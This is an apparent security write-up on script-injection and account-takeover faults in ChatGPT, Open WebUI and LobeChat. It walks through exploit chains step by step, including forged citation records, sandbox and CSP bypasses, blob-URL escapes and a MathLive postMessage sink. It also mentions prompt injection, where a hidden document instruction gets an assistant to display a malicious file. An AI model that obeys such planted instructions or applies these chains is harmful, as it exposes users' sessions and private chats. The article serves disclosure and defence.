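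This is called mass assignment, where a server saves whatever fields a user sends without checking which ones the user may set. For example, a profile form might ask only for a name and a photo, but a user could add a field that marks them as an administrator. If the server saves that field, the user becomes an administrator. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* reports that OWASP merged mass assignment with excessive data exposure in its 2023 list, because in both cases a server fails to check permissions on individual fields. ChatGPT had both problems. It let users write citation records, and it exposed file IDs, which Shen and colleagues class as excessive data exposure.

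The forged record still had to make ChatGPT's page use the interface for knowledge files. Masas did this by filling the ID field with the file's real ID, followed by the rest of a download address, including the GPT's ID, and a hash sign. The page inserted this value into the address it was building. Browsers don't send anything after a hash sign to the server, so the text the page added after it had no effect. Imperva doesn't count this as a separate fault, but it resembles XSS because the page inserted a value without encoding it, and the value changed the structure of the address.

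The complete attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker attaches an HTML file, with the fixed nonce in its script tag, to a public GPT.
2. The attacker sends ChatGPT a message posing as the assistant, with a citation that points to this file.
3. The attacker shares the conversation and sends the link to a victim.
4. The victim opens the link while logged in and clicks a citation.
5. ChatGPT's page downloads the file and opens it as a blob URL, and the script runs in ChatGPT's origin.

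The attack worked when Masas tried it with a second account. In Ynetnews' *Israeli research reveals ChatGPT weak spots, saves millions from being hacked*, Masas describes a conversation that gave full control of any account that accessed it, but he doesn't mention that the user also had to click the citation. The attack involved no prompt injection. In the self-XSS test, the model quoted a file on request, as it was supposed to. In the shared version, the attacker wrote the citation, so the model didn't have to quote the file.

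OpenAI fixed the flaw by removing the blob. ChatGPT's page instead opened the download address directly, so the file no longer automatically inherited the chat page's origin. Masas examined the new code and found no way to attack it, because a conversation's metadata could not directly set the download address.

### A citation link that contained a script

The server still accepted forged citation records, so Masas looked for other places where the page used them and found the links to cited websites. The page took each link's address directly from the citation record, so an attacker could replace it with a script address such as `javascript:alert(1)`. The DeepSeek attack used the same kind of address in an embedded frame.

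Encoding doesn't prevent this attack, because the string contains no tag and is a valid value for a link. React didn't stop it either. *React 19 Upgrade Guide* (Hanlon, 2024), published two months after Imperva's findings, lists an error for JavaScript URLs among the new version's changes.

An ordinary click on the forged link did not run the script, because the link was set to open in a new tab and browsers typically respond to that with a blank page marked as blocked. In Imperva's *Hacking Microsoft and Wix with Keyboard Shortcuts*, Masas explains that the script does run if the user holds Ctrl while clicking, or clicks with the middle mouse button. Masas had already used this against Microsoft's My Apps portal and Wix's marketplace, and had asked Google whether the blocked page was meant as a security feature. Google said it was not. Masas suspects that the blocked page leads testers to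 dismiss real faults, and admits to having done so once.

The attack therefore needed a victim to hold down a key and click a link in a conversation they had no reason to trust. Masas arranged this through another website, which was possible because ChatGPT let other sites embed its pages in a frame. The demonstration page loaded the shared conversation in an invisible frame, positioned so that a click anywhere would land on the forged citation. The page displayed the text "Hold ⌘ and click to open me in a new tab". Anyone who did so ran the attacker's script on chat.openai.com without seeing ChatGPT.

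Imperva doesn't explain why ChatGPT's CSP, which had blocked the script in the first HTML file, did not block this one.

### Escaping from the frame

The script now had ChatGPT's origin but could not reach the victim's session, because browsers restrict what an embedded page can use. SameSite, a cookie setting, can stop the browser from sending a site's cookies when another site embeds it. Storage partitioning gives an embedded site separate storage for each site that embeds it. Chrome has done this for all users since version 115, according to Google's *Storage Partitioning*. ChatGPT had neither its session cookie nor its usual localStorage in the invisible frame, so the victim was effectively logged out there.

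Masas used a blob URL to get around both restrictions. The script in the frame created a blob containing a new HTML page, then sent the whole browser tab to the blob's address. The new page had ChatGPT's origin because a ChatGPT page had created it. It was also no longer embedded in another site, so the browser gave it access to the victim's normal cookies and storage. The attacker could then obtain an access token that worked for about two and a half days, according to Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot*.

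Imperva points out that the two restrictions are meant to prevent cross-site tracking and forged requests, and that XSS is outside their threat model. Browsers have since tightened the rules for blob URLs but have kept the exception that Masas used. W3C's draft lets a page fetch a blob only from the same storage partition, but it exempts navigation of a whole tab or window. Chrome adopted this rule and its exception in version 137, in May 2025. A later message in *Implement and Ship*, the Chrome team's thread begun by Liu (2024), says that a bug limited the change to users who had disabled third-party cookies, and that Chrome would apply it to everyone from version 142.

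Chrome's change also prevents a page from keeping control of a blob page that it opens across sites. That would probably not have stopped Masas, who could include the script in the blob page itself. In June 2025, standards developers discussed a more relevant change, which would make a blob page keep the storage partition of the page that created it. With that change, the page opened in this attack would have had the same separate storage as the frame. Williams (2025), a Chrome developer, replied that some sites might rely on the existing behaviour. The discussion was about media files that failed to load, not attacks.

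OpenAI fixed the link flaw within a few hours of receiving Masas's demonstration. After the fix, ChatGPT's page checked each citation address and accepted only email addresses, telephone numbers and web addresses starting with https. A list of allowed schemes is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks schemes the developers haven't thought of.

### Which faults were harmless alone?

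Most of these faults gave an attacker little or nothing without the others:

| Fault | What it allowed alone | Reported fix |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT opened cited files as blob URLs | Display of an HTML file as a ChatGPT page, with its script blocked if the nonce had changed properly | OpenAI removed the blob |
| The CSP nonce never changed | Nothing, unless an attacker could also insert a script | Imperva mentions none |
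| Any account could download a public GPT's knowledge files | Copying of a builder's files | Shen and colleagues later found a restriction |
| The server accepted messages posing as the assistant | Fake answers in a conversation | Imperva mentions none |
| The server accepted user-written citation records | False or misleading citations | Imperva mentions none |
| Citation links accepted script addresses | Nothing, if only ChatGPT could set the address | OpenAI restricted the addresses |
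| Other sites could embed ChatGPT | Tricking users into clicking in a page where they were logged out | Imperva mentions none |

The fixed nonce and the unchecked link address were harmless alone. The knowledge-file fault exposed other people's documents even by itself, but it could not run a script. A team that assessed each fault separately could reasonably have given most of them a low priority.

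Both attacks on other users depended on forged citation records. If OpenAI had made the server reject those records after Masas's first report, the link attack would have failed too. But the blob would still have been unsafe, because a user could have uploaded a harmful file and clicked a genuine citation. OpenAI also needed to fix the places where the page ran the attacker's content, and it did so both times. After the first fix, however, attackers could still write to a record that other parts of the page trusted.

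OpenAI later restricted downloads of GPTs' knowledge files, but the restriction did not cover copies of those files. When Shen and colleagues asked a GPT for a download link to one of its files, the link worked for the builder but gave other users an error. They then asked the GPT to copy the file and link to the copy. This worked on 284 of the 296 GPTs they tested that had Code Interpreter, a tool for running programs, switched on, and on none of the 154 without it.

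## Why did file previews in Open WebUI keep exposing accounts?

Open WebUI is an open-source chat platform that organisations run on their own servers. Users can upload files, share chats and open previews, much as they can on ChatGPT. Open WebUI's developers have repeatedly had to make the kind of repair that OpenAI seems to have made to ChatGPT's file viewer only once. Between March 2025 and October 2026, public databases listed at least 16 faults that let one user's content run as code in another user's session.

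Any of these could lead to account takeover, because Open WebUI keeps its session token in localStorage and sends no CSP of its own by default. The attacker normally needs access to an account on the same installation, which could be a colleague's account opened with a stolen password. The best target is an administrator, whose account also lets the attacker run code on the server.

The table lists each fault by its CVE number, a public identifier for software faults. The dates show when each CVE record appeared, often long after the fix, so the version numbers are out of order.

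| Published | Fault | Entry point | Cause | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2025 | CVE-2024-7044 | File attached to a chat | File type | Databases disagree |
| 5 May 2025 | CVE-2025-46571 | HTML upload | File type | 0.6.6 |
| 19 February 2026 | CVE-2026-26193 | Content embedded in a reply | Frame | 0.6.44 |
| 19 February 2026 | CVE-2026-26192 | Citation preview | Frame | 0.7.0 |
| 15 May 2026 | CVE-2026-45299 | User's profile picture | File type | 0.8.0 |
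| 15 May 2026 | CVE-2026-44549 | Excel preview | Unsanitised HTML | 0.8.0 |
| 15 May 2026 | CVE-2026-45318 | Excel and Word previews | Unsanitised HTML | 0.9.3 |
| 15 May 2026 | CVE-2026-45315 | Audio upload | File type | 0.9.3 |
| 23 June 2026 | CVE-2026-54011 | Diagram in a Markdown preview | Unsanitised HTML | 0.9.6 |
| 23 June 2026 | CVE-2026-54013 | Model's profile picture | File type | 0.9.6 |
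| 9 July 2026 | CVE-2026-59214 | Python code in a shared chat | Code run in the site's origin | 0.10.0 |
| By 13 July 2026 | CVE-2026-45303 | HTML view of a chat | Frame | 0.6.5 |
| 15 July 2026 | CVE-2026-56398 | Picture from an outside login | File type | 0.9.5 |
| 4 August 2026 | CVE-2026-70486, also PYSEC-2026-3641 | HTML file on a terminal server | Frame | 0.11.0 |
| 9 September 2026 | CVE-2026-87995 | Web page on a terminal server | Frame | 0.11.1 |
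| 12 October 2026 | CVE-2026-109290 | Word preview | Unsanitised HTML | 0.11.4 |

Apart from the Python fault, each preview flaw arose because the server let the attacker choose a file's type, the page inserted a converted document as HTML, or a sandboxed frame kept the site's origin.

### Uploads that became web pages

If a server takes a file's media type from the uploader, the uploader decides whether the file can run script.

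The oldest record concerns files attached to chats in version 0.3.8. MITRE's *Stored XSS in open-webui/open-webui* (2025) dates the CVE number to July 2024, eight months before the record was published. GitLab's *CVE-2024-7044* (2025) lists no fixed version, but Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation ('Cross-site Scripting')* lists versions before 0.5.17 as affected.

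An uploaded HTML file could still run script in version 0.6.5. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2713* (2026) describes an upload where the attacker gave the file a name ending in .html and set its type to text/html. Open WebUI then displayed the file as a page in its own origin. A file containing only a script caused an error, so the tester had to add a heading. The tester suspected a filter, but the error could also have come from a text extractor that found no text.

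Only the uploader and administrators could open the file, which protected ordinary users. OSV's *CVE-2025-46571* (2025) treats this restriction as a limit on the damage, but an attacker could still send the link to an administrator, whose account they would most want to take over.

Audio files had a similar fault a year later. When Open WebUI transcribed a recording, it saved the file in a cache folder with the extension from the user's file name. The server later set the file's type from that extension when someone requested it. OSV's *CVE-2026-45315* (2026) describes a file that is valid as both a WAV recording and HTML. If the attacker gave it a name ending in .html, anyone who opened its link received a web page. The server also omitted the Content-Disposition header, which can tell a browser to download a file instead of opening it.

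Profile pictures are easier to overlook. An SVG image is made of tags, like an HTML page, and can contain script. Browsers run that script when somebody opens the image's own address, but not when a page shows it as an ordinary picture.

Before version 0.8.0, users could set their profile picture to a data URI (an address that contains the file itself) of any type, according to CVELogic. The developers fixed this for users' pictures and for those of webhooks, which are automated senders of messages, but SVG files could still get in by two other routes:

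- People can log in with an account from another service, which supplies a picture. Open WebUI guessed the picture's type from the end of its address, and OSV's *CVE-2026-56398* (2026) says this let SVG files past the check until 0.9.5.
- Users can build custom models, which have pictures too. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54013* (2026), the developers "forgot to apply the same fix" there. They did so in 0.9.6.

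### Spreadsheets that became HTML

A browser can't display an Excel file, so Open WebUI converted the spreadsheet to an HTML table and inserted it in the page. OSV's *GHSA-jwf8-pv5p-vhmc* describes a spreadsheet with an image tag typed into a cell. The converter passed the tag through, and the preview opened an alert box. The attack also worked in shared chats, although the victim had to open the attachment and choose the preview. Open WebUI fixed this in 0.8.0.

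Despite the fix, the same unsanitised table came back at some point after 0.8.0, according to Corgea's *Open WebUI has stored XSS via unsanitized Office/Excel/DOCX file preview rendering*, a copy of the project's advisory. By then, Word previews and a second panel for viewing Office files had the same fault. Open WebUI fixed all of these in 0.9.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-44549* (2026), on the original fault, and *CVE-2026-45318* (2026), on its return, came out within 17 minutes of each other on 15 May 2026.

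Word previews were unsafe again from version 0.11.1 until 0.11.4, according to vuln.today's *Open Webui*, a page that collects vulnerability records. Markdown previews also had a problem with diagrams, which Open WebUI drew using Mermaid, a library that turns short text descriptions into SVG drawings. *CVE-2026-54011* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that Open WebUI ran Mermaid at its "loose" security level and inserted the drawing as HTML.

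Open WebUI uses Svelte, a framework that, like React, inserts strings as text unless a developer tells it to render them as HTML. Corgea's copy of the advisory reports 23 places in version 0.8.12 where developers did this. In nine of them, the code first sanitised the string with the DOMPurify library. The advisory confirmed that three of the other 14 were exploitable, and all three were file previews.

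The advisory said only that the remaining 11, which included formulas and highlighted program code, had "varying levels of inherent safety". Formulas later proved unsafe when KaTeX, the library Open WebUI uses to draw them, ran out of stack space. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Open-Webui package* describes a formula that causes this. Open WebUI then inserted the formula's source as HTML, including any script in it. A reviewer who checked only KaTeX's normal output would have missed this.

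### Why two permissions cancel the sandbox

By default, the browser blocks scripts in a sandboxed frame and gives the document an opaque origin, which matches no other origin. Developers can lift individual restrictions by adding permissions to the frame's `sandbox` attribute. `allow-scripts` lets the document run scripts, and `allow-same-origin` lets it keep the origin it would have without the sandbox.

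The effect of `allow-same-origin` therefore depends on where the document came from. A file from a separate domain keeps that domain's origin, so its script still can't access the surrounding page's data. A contributor to a Mozilla forum discussion points out that the danger exists only when the frame and page share an origin. Open WebUI's previews shared the page's origin because it served the files from its own address or put their HTML directly into the frame.

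Neither permission is enough for a takeover. With only `allow-same-origin`, the document has the site's origin but no script to use it. With only `allow-scripts`, the script runs but can't read the site's data. With both, the script can do either of the following:

- It can read the session token from localStorage immediately, because storage belongs to the origin.
- It can reach into the surrounding page, remove the sandbox attribute from its own frame and reload itself. The browser applies the sandbox when it loads a document, so the reloaded document has no restrictions.

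The HTML standard already contained a warning about the second method by the time Zbarsky (2014) discussed the passage on a W3C mailing list. An attacker who only wants the token doesn't need the second method.

Open WebUI's HTML view of a chat had both permissions until version 0.6.5. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45303* says that the sandbox still blocked a few functions, such as displaying an alert box. A tester who checks for XSS with an alert box could easily miss the fault, because the script would run without the box appearing. A penetration test for a customer found the fault, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2704* (2026).

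Records from February 2026 describe two more unsafe frames. Users could edit a stored chat and add an `embeds` field to a reply. Open WebUI loaded the field's contents in a frame with both permissions, even if the setting for same-origin frames was off, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-26193 Detail* (2026). Users could also add a field to a cited document that made the citation preview display the document's contents as HTML. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26192* (2026) does not list that frame's permissions but reports that script ran, including in shared chats. CVELogic's *Open WebUI vulnerable to Stored XSS via iFrame in citations model* (2026) dates this record to 19 February.

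Both attacks relied on mass assignment, as the forged citations on ChatGPT did.

### A preview that opened without a click

In version 0.9.0, Open WebUI's developers added a way to preview HTML files from a terminal server, a separate system where users and their models can run commands and keep files. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3641* (2026) describes how such a file could take over an account. If Ana's firm used Open WebUI with a shared terminal server, the attack could go like this:

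1. Somebody with an ordinary account saves an HTML file containing a script on the terminal server.
2. In Ana's chat, the model calls `display_file`, a tool that asks Open WebUI to show a file.
3. Open WebUI opens the preview immediately, without a click from Ana.
4. The frame requests the file from an address on Open WebUI, which fetches it from the terminal server and passes it on.
5. The frame has both permissions, so the script runs in Open WebUI's origin and reads Ana's session token.

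If the frame had loaded the file directly from the terminal server, the same-origin policy would have stopped the script from reading Ana's token. Open WebUI removed that protection by relaying the file under its own address, much as ChatGPT did when it opened downloaded files as blobs.

The attacker still has to get the file written and displayed. According to OSV, this takes "a prompt-injection or a social step". For example, a colleague could ask Ana to have the assistant open a report, or add a hidden instruction to a document her assistant will read, telling it to display the file. The attacker could also use prompt injection to make a model write the file. OSV rated the attack's complexity as high because of this step and scored the fault 8.2 out of 10. OSV reports no test of the prompt injection, so we don't know how often a model would comply.

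In *LLM Output Unpredictability*, Open WebUI's developers count prompt injection as a vulnerability only when the model triggers a fault in the application's own code, which is close to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's view. They also say that a model can't exceed the privileges of the user it works for. That was true here, but it didn't protect Ana, because she was allowed to display the file and the script could then use all her other privileges.

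The default installation has no terminal server, so many users were never at risk. An administrator who had set a strict CSP for files from the terminal server was also safe. The user setting for same-origin frames was off by default, but this gave no protection because the new preview code never checked it.

In version 0.11.0, the developers made this preview obey the setting, so the file now gets an opaque origin unless the user chooses otherwise. HTML previews still work normally. OSV published its record of the same fault, *CVE-2026-70486* (2026), on 4 August 2026.

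### Python in the browser

Open WebUI can also run Python in the user's browser with Pyodide. Until version 0.10.0, it did this in a web worker, a background program that shares the page's origin. An attacker could share a chat containing Python code. When a victim clicked Run, the code could send requests to Open WebUI, and the browser attached the victim's session cookie to them. The Run button was meant to run code, but it gave that code too much access. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3590* (2026) points out that the attack needed no separate XSS sink.

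The developers moved Python to a frame with `allow-scripts` but not `allow-same-origin`. Requests from that frame to Open WebUI now come from a different origin, so the browser leaves out the session cookie and blocks them. The code can't read the token or the surrounding page either. Python otherwise works as before and can still contact outside sites. Administrators can turn on a setting that saves Python's files between sessions, but it brings back the old worker and its risk.

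OSV's record *CVE-2026-59214* (2026) is dated 9 July 2026. For the next few releases, Open WebUI ran Python in a properly isolated frame while its terminal preview still used both permissions. Someone on the project evidently knew how to isolate untrusted code, but the team had not done it everywhere.

### LobeChat's SVG pictures

LobeChat, another open-source chat application, had a related fault in how it displayed a model's replies. A model can mark part of its reply, such as a drawing, as an artifact for LobeChat to show separately. GCVE's *GHSA-M79R-R765-5F9J* (2025) explains that LobeChat inserted SVG artifacts as raw HTML. LobeChat uses React, so a developer had to override the framework's protection with the `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` property.

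Scripts in Open WebUI's SVG images ran only when someone opened the image separately, whereas LobeChat inserted the SVG directly into the chat page. In the LobeChat advisory's demonstration, the user asks the model to repeat a prepared artifact, which is self-XSS because users trigger the script in their own session. The advisory also lists prompt injection from a malicious web page and compromised tools that send content to the chat as possible routes, but demonstrates neither.

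The consequences were worse in LobeChat's desktop version, where script in the chat window could make the main program open links. The program didn't check what it was opening, so the script could start other software on the computer, such as the calculator in the demonstration. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59417* (2025), dated 18 September 2025, lists 1.129.4 as the fixed version.

### Why the fixes missed neighbouring code

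The terminal preview reintroduced a fault that Open WebUI's developers had already fixed in an earlier preview. The earlier one placed HTML directly in a frame, and they had secured it by making `allow-same-origin` optional and adding a CSP to the document. Those protections were specific to that preview, so the one they later wrote for files on terminal servers did not get them automatically. They gave it a fixed list of permissions that included `allow-same-origin`.

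The fix to the terminal's file preview was also narrow. Open WebUI has a second preview, called a port preview, which shows web pages from programs running on a terminal server. Its frame had contained the same two permissions since 0.8.11, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87995* (2026). The developers fixed the file preview in 0.11.0 but didn't fix the port preview until 0.11.1. Their source files, FilePreview.svelte and PortPreview.svelte, are in the same folder. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-87995* describes the permissions as hardcoded, so a text search for `allow-same-origin` would have found them.

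Open WebUI missed another chance to catch the unsafe terminal frame in FilePreview.svelte. One of the unsafe Office previews it fixed in 0.9.3 was in the same file, and the frame had been there for three releases by then. Whoever sanitised that preview probably had the file open but was looking for a different problem.

Developers can automate this kind of search. Biome's *noUnsafeIframeSandbox (HTML)* describes a code-checking rule that reports frames with both permissions. Missing sanitisation is harder to find, because many uses of raw HTML are legitimate. Corgea's copy of the advisory recommends a shared component that always applies DOMPurify, so raw HTML anywhere else would stand out in a review.

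The spreadsheet fault came back for a different reason. The developers had already fixed it in the right place, but the old code later returned, and the public records don't show how. An automated test that opened the malicious spreadsheet before each release should have caught this.

Some fixes outside the previews were also incomplete. GitLab's list describes a check on file paths that was supposed to keep decoding an address until it stopped changing. The code stopped after eight rounds, so an attacker could get past it by encoding the address nine times.

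### Poor code or close scrutiny?

vuln.today lists 91 CVEs for Open WebUI. In Open WebUI's *Security Policy*, the developers argue that a long public history shows "active scrutiny", and that it does not measure how fragile the software is. They report a very high volume of submissions and published 19 advisories on 27 and 28 September 2026 alone.

The number of CVE records is a poor measure because some databases count records that have been rejected. Open WebUI's *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases* says that 26 CVEs against the project had been rejected by 30 October 2026, yet one database still showed all 26 as active and another showed 20. One rejected record, described in Open WebUI's *CVE-2024-12868*, concerned a fault in a third-party library. The bug bounty platform huntr published it and withdrew it 26 days later without telling the project. These accounts come from Open WebUI,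 which has an interest in a lower count, but anyone can check a record's status in the official CVE list.

Publication dates also make some older faults look new in 2026. Open WebUI fixed its HTML chat view in version 0.6.5, more than a year before OSV published its entry for the fault in July 2026. The next version, 0.6.6, was already out by May 2025.

Other practices make the count too low. Open WebUI publishes no advisory for a fault reported after a fix exists, and it combines reports of the same kind of fault into one advisory. It also ignores reports made through other platforms. In 2025, huntr listed several reports about Open WebUI as pending, including one about XSS in artifacts.

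The repeated faults are better evidence about the code than the total number of faults. People may have found the port preview fault a month after the file preview fault because they were examining the project closely, but that doesn't explain why both frames had the same unsafe permissions, or why an Excel preview became unsafe again after the developers had fixed it. Those were development mistakes, though quite ordinary ones for a project that adds features quickly.

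Open WebUI's code is public, so outsiders can search every preview for a known mistake, and its users need advisories to know when to upgrade. A company that runs its own site can fix a fault without telling anyone. The DeepSeek and ChatGPT faults became public because the researchers who found them wrote about them. The repeated faults in Open WebUI's file previews therefore do not show that it is less safe than commercial chat sites.

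## Does a sandboxed preview protect the account?

Open WebUI's developers could have avoided many of their preview faults by never running script from a file or a reply. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run such script on purpose, because people use chat sites to make things that need it, such as a loan calculator or a small game. The usual protection is a sandboxed frame with a different origin from the chat page, which should keep the script away from the user's session.

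In October 2026, ChatGPT's preview frame kept script out of the chat page, but an attacker could still take over an account. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how a preview sent a message to the main page, where a maths library turned part of the message into HTML. Goyal works at Parameter, the security firm that reported the fault to OpenAI, which fixed it on 26 October.

### Why platforms run other people's code

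OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* lists HTML pages, React components, SVG images, Mermaid diagrams and Vega charts among the content ChatGPT can preview. ChatGPT could safely show all of these as source code, but that would be of little use to someone who asked for a working calculator.

Anthropic calls its version artifacts. According to Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them*, an artifact can call Claude, Anthropic's model, which makes the artifact a small app. Other people can use it by signing in with their own Claude accounts.

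Gemini, Google's assistant, has a similar feature called Canvas, which lets people share apps by public link. Google's *Canvas safety and security in Gemini Apps* explains that if an app shares data between its users, anyone with the link can see or edit that data. Such an app may display a stranger's text even if its creator is honest. If it inserts that text as HTML, it has an ordinary stored XSS vulnerability. How well the app is isolated then determines whether the stranger's script can reach the user's Google account or only the app.

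### A separate address for each preview

Google's *Securely hosting user data* (2023) describes a design for serving active files from an isolated subdomain, such as product.usercontent.google.com. The simplest version adds a `sandbox` directive to the CSP that the server sends with each file. The directive therefore still applies when someone opens the file's address directly in a tab, where a frame's `sandbox` attribute has no effect.

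If all previews shared one domain, they would also share an origin, and one user's preview could read data that another had stored. *Safe Content Frame*, an assistant-ui component based on Google's design, prevents this by giving each preview its own hostname. The parent domain is on the Public Suffix List, which browsers use to tell where one owner's addresses end and another's begin. Hostnames under a listed domain can't share cookies, so the listing also avoids the cookie problem with a subdomain like files.chat.example.

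Claude's artifacts work similarly. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* reports that each web artifact has its own address under frame.claudeusercontent.com, so two artifacts can't access each other. The CSP lets an artifact run its own script but connect only to its own origin. Users see a different address. Anthropic's documentation describes artifacts from Claude Code, its coding agent, as pages at a private URL on claude.ai. That page is presumably a viewer that loads the artifact in a frame.

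Anthropic has used sandboxed frames for Artifacts since the feature began. *How Anthropic built Artifacts* (Willison, 2024) quotes Anthropic's engineers, who said they used these frames with "full-site process isolation" to protect the user's main Claude.ai session from malicious artifacts. With this isolation, the browser runs the framed site in a separate process on the user's computer.

OpenAI's help pages give less detail, but they say that previews run in a sandbox and that ChatGPT may ask for permission before a preview connects to an outside site. OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT*, about an earlier form of these previews, explains that ChatGPT asks because a preview might contact another site just to fetch an image, or might send that site something the user told ChatGPT. Once the user agrees, the preview can communicate with the site. In enterprise workspaces, network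 access for Canvas code is off by default.

For Gemini, Google's published design is presumably the basis of Canvas, though its advice to Canvas users concentrates on data and sharing.

A site without a spare domain can still restrict a preview's connections by writing a CSP at the top of the preview's HTML. In *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe*, Willison (2026) found that script in the frame couldn't then remove the policy in Chromium or Firefox, even when it replaced the whole document.

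The isolation thus has to keep the preview's script away from the session and stop it from sending out whatever the preview contains. Parameter bypassed the first protection, and another security firm, Check Point, bypassed the second.

### Why a message needs a checked sender

Two pages with different origins sometimes need to communicate. For example, a preview may need to send its height to the chat page so that the page can resize the frame. Browsers provide a function for this, `postMessage`, which a script calls on another window to send it data. The browser delivers the data to any script in that window that has registered a message listener.

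The same-origin policy stops a preview from reading the page around it, but the preview can still send that page a message. Goyal compares this messaging function to a mail slot in a locked door.

The browser labels each message with the sender's origin, and the sender can't forge the label. But the browser has no list of the senders a page trusts, so it delivers the message anyway, and the listener has to check the label. If the listener doesn't check, a malicious frame can send it the same commands as the site's own code.

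The sender can name the origin that should receive a message, and the browser won't deliver it anywhere else. This keeps private data from reaching the wrong page, but it doesn't protect the receiver, because an attacker can address a message to any page. For the exchange to be safe, the receiver must also check the sender's origin. assistant-ui's component addresses its messages to the frame's exact origin, and the frame accepts content only from the origin of the page that uses it.

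Strict sandboxing makes it harder for a page to check where a message came from. Frames with an opaque origin all have the origin "null", so a listener that accepts messages from "null" accepts them from every such frame. The listener must instead check which window sent the message.

Another way to control messages is to put a second frame between the page and the frame that holds the model's HTML. Kinlan's *&lt;generate-html&gt; Web Component* describes a tool that does this with two nested sandboxed frames. The outer frame offers the page a few functions and handles all communication with the inner one. The frames have null origins because they are sandboxed, although Kinlan attributes this to blob URLs.

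Unsafe message handling is easy to miss. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI Atlas Browser* describes an XSS vulnerability involving `postMessage` on forums.openai.com. The researchers found it by reading code themselves for a few days, after an automated search of several OpenAI sites had produced no quick results.

### From a graph to a script

Goyal first asked what an isolated preview could still communicate with. When a script in the preview tried to read the main ChatGPT page, the browser correctly blocked it. The same conversation contained an interactive graph, which turned out to matter more than anything in the preview.

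ChatGPT's main page loaded MathLive, a library for displaying and typing formulas, to draw the graph. MathLive includes an on-screen keyboard for mathematical symbols. Loading the library installed a listener for messages about this keyboard, even if the user never opened it. Like any library a page loads, MathLive ran with all of ChatGPT's privileges in the browser.

The listener's origin policy was "none", so it accepted messages from any address. MathLive also let windows it hadn't approved change its settings. Its developers may have added the listener so that formula boxes in different frames could share one keyboard, but that wouldn't explain why unapproved windows could change the settings.

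The preview sent two messages. The first replaced the keyboard's layout, which could contain HTML, and the second made MathLive show the keyboard. MathLive then joined the new layout into a string and inserted it in the main page as HTML, which was the sink. The string passed through a helper function called `createHTML`, which only marked it as trusted and returned it unchanged, although the function at first looked to Goyal like a sanitiser.

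The attacker could now put HTML in ChatGPT's page but could not yet run scripts, because browsers ignore script tags inserted this way. Goyal's HTML therefore contained an embedded frame. A frame can carry a whole document in its `srcdoc` attribute, and script tags in that document run normally. Unless the frame is sandboxed, the document also gets the origin of the surrounding page. MathLive inserted the frame without a sandbox, so the browser treated the frame's contents as part of chatgpt.com.

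The last obstacle was ChatGPT's Content Security Policy (CSP), which also applied in the new frame. It blocked scripts written directly in the HTML but allowed scripts from YouTube. One YouTube address returned a script that began with a function name taken from the request. YouTube reported invalid names, but only after repeating them in its response. An attacker could therefore put code in place of the name, and the browser would receive it as a script from an approved site.

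That script ran as chatgpt.com, so it could call the same interfaces as ChatGPT's own page, using the victim's login. In Parameter's test, it listed the victim's conversations, opened a private one and sent part of it to an outside server.

The original preview stayed inside its sandbox, but it caused trusted code in the main page to create a second frame without a sandbox.

### Why the uploaded file failed when shared

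In the first working version, the messages came from a ChatGPT app that Goyal controlled. Apps are outside services that users can connect to ChatGPT, so the victim would have had to connect or use this one first.

Goyal then put the attack in an HTML attachment. ChatGPT opened the attachment in the same sandboxed preview, where its script could send the two messages. This version would have mattered most to Ana. If she had uploaded the supplier's quote.html to a ChatGPT conversation with a graph in it and opened the preview, the script in the file could have used her account. A bookkeeper might well have no such graph. The quote could have included a hidden instruction to draw one, but the model might not have followed it.

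The attack did not work through a shared link. When Goyal published the conversation, the share kept the malicious attachment but dropped the harmless graph that came before it. Without the graph, ChatGPT did not load MathLive in the main page, so no listener received the messages the file sent.

The version that worked used no uploaded file. Goyal put a real graph in an ordinary conversation, followed by an assistant reply containing a block of HTML for ChatGPT to preview. Sharing the conversation preserved both the graph and the HTML. KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the model had generated the HTML. This was not prompt injection, because the attacker was using the model in their own conversation. The victim didn't need to send ChatGPT any messages.

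In the most stable version, the victim opened the link and clicked the normal Preview button. Goyal later marked the HTML so that the preview opened automatically, and the victim only had to open the link. This worked three times in a separate account, and the alert box appeared after about 4.5 seconds. Because the graph and the preview loaded independently, the preview could send its messages before MathLive was there to receive them.

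### What the October fix changed

The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) gives Parameter's three root causes:

1. MathLive let any frame change its keyboard settings by message, because it didn't check the sender.
2. The message could carry raw HTML as part of a keyboard layout.
3. That HTML could create an unsandboxed frame with ChatGPT's origin.

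Parameter reported the fault on 18 October. OpenAI confirmed it on 21 October, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). By 26 October, both versions of ChatGPT's web interface then in use rejected the messages that the attack relied on. Users did not have to install anything.

The YouTube address is not on the list. The Hacker News points out that if OpenAI had blocked only YouTube, an untrusted preview could still have inserted HTML in the main page. The attacker might then have found another permitted script, or used no script and displayed a false message that appeared to come from ChatGPT.

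Rejecting the messages addresses the first cause by blocking the path from the preview to the sink, but it doesn't make the sink itself safe. Any other way of supplying a keyboard layout would need its own check. OpenAI's 2024 repair of the citation viewer had a similar limit.

Aikido (2026) records a separate XSS fault in how MathLive converted formulas to HTML. The library inserted ordinary text from formulas without output encoding, so a site that displayed a stranger's formula could run the stranger's script. MathLive fixed this in version 0.110.0. The attack doesn't need a preview or a message, so isolating previews would not prevent it.

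### How a popup defeated Lockdown Mode

An attacker can obtain a conversation without taking over the account. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to make such leaks harder, for enterprise, education and healthcare plans in February 2026. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

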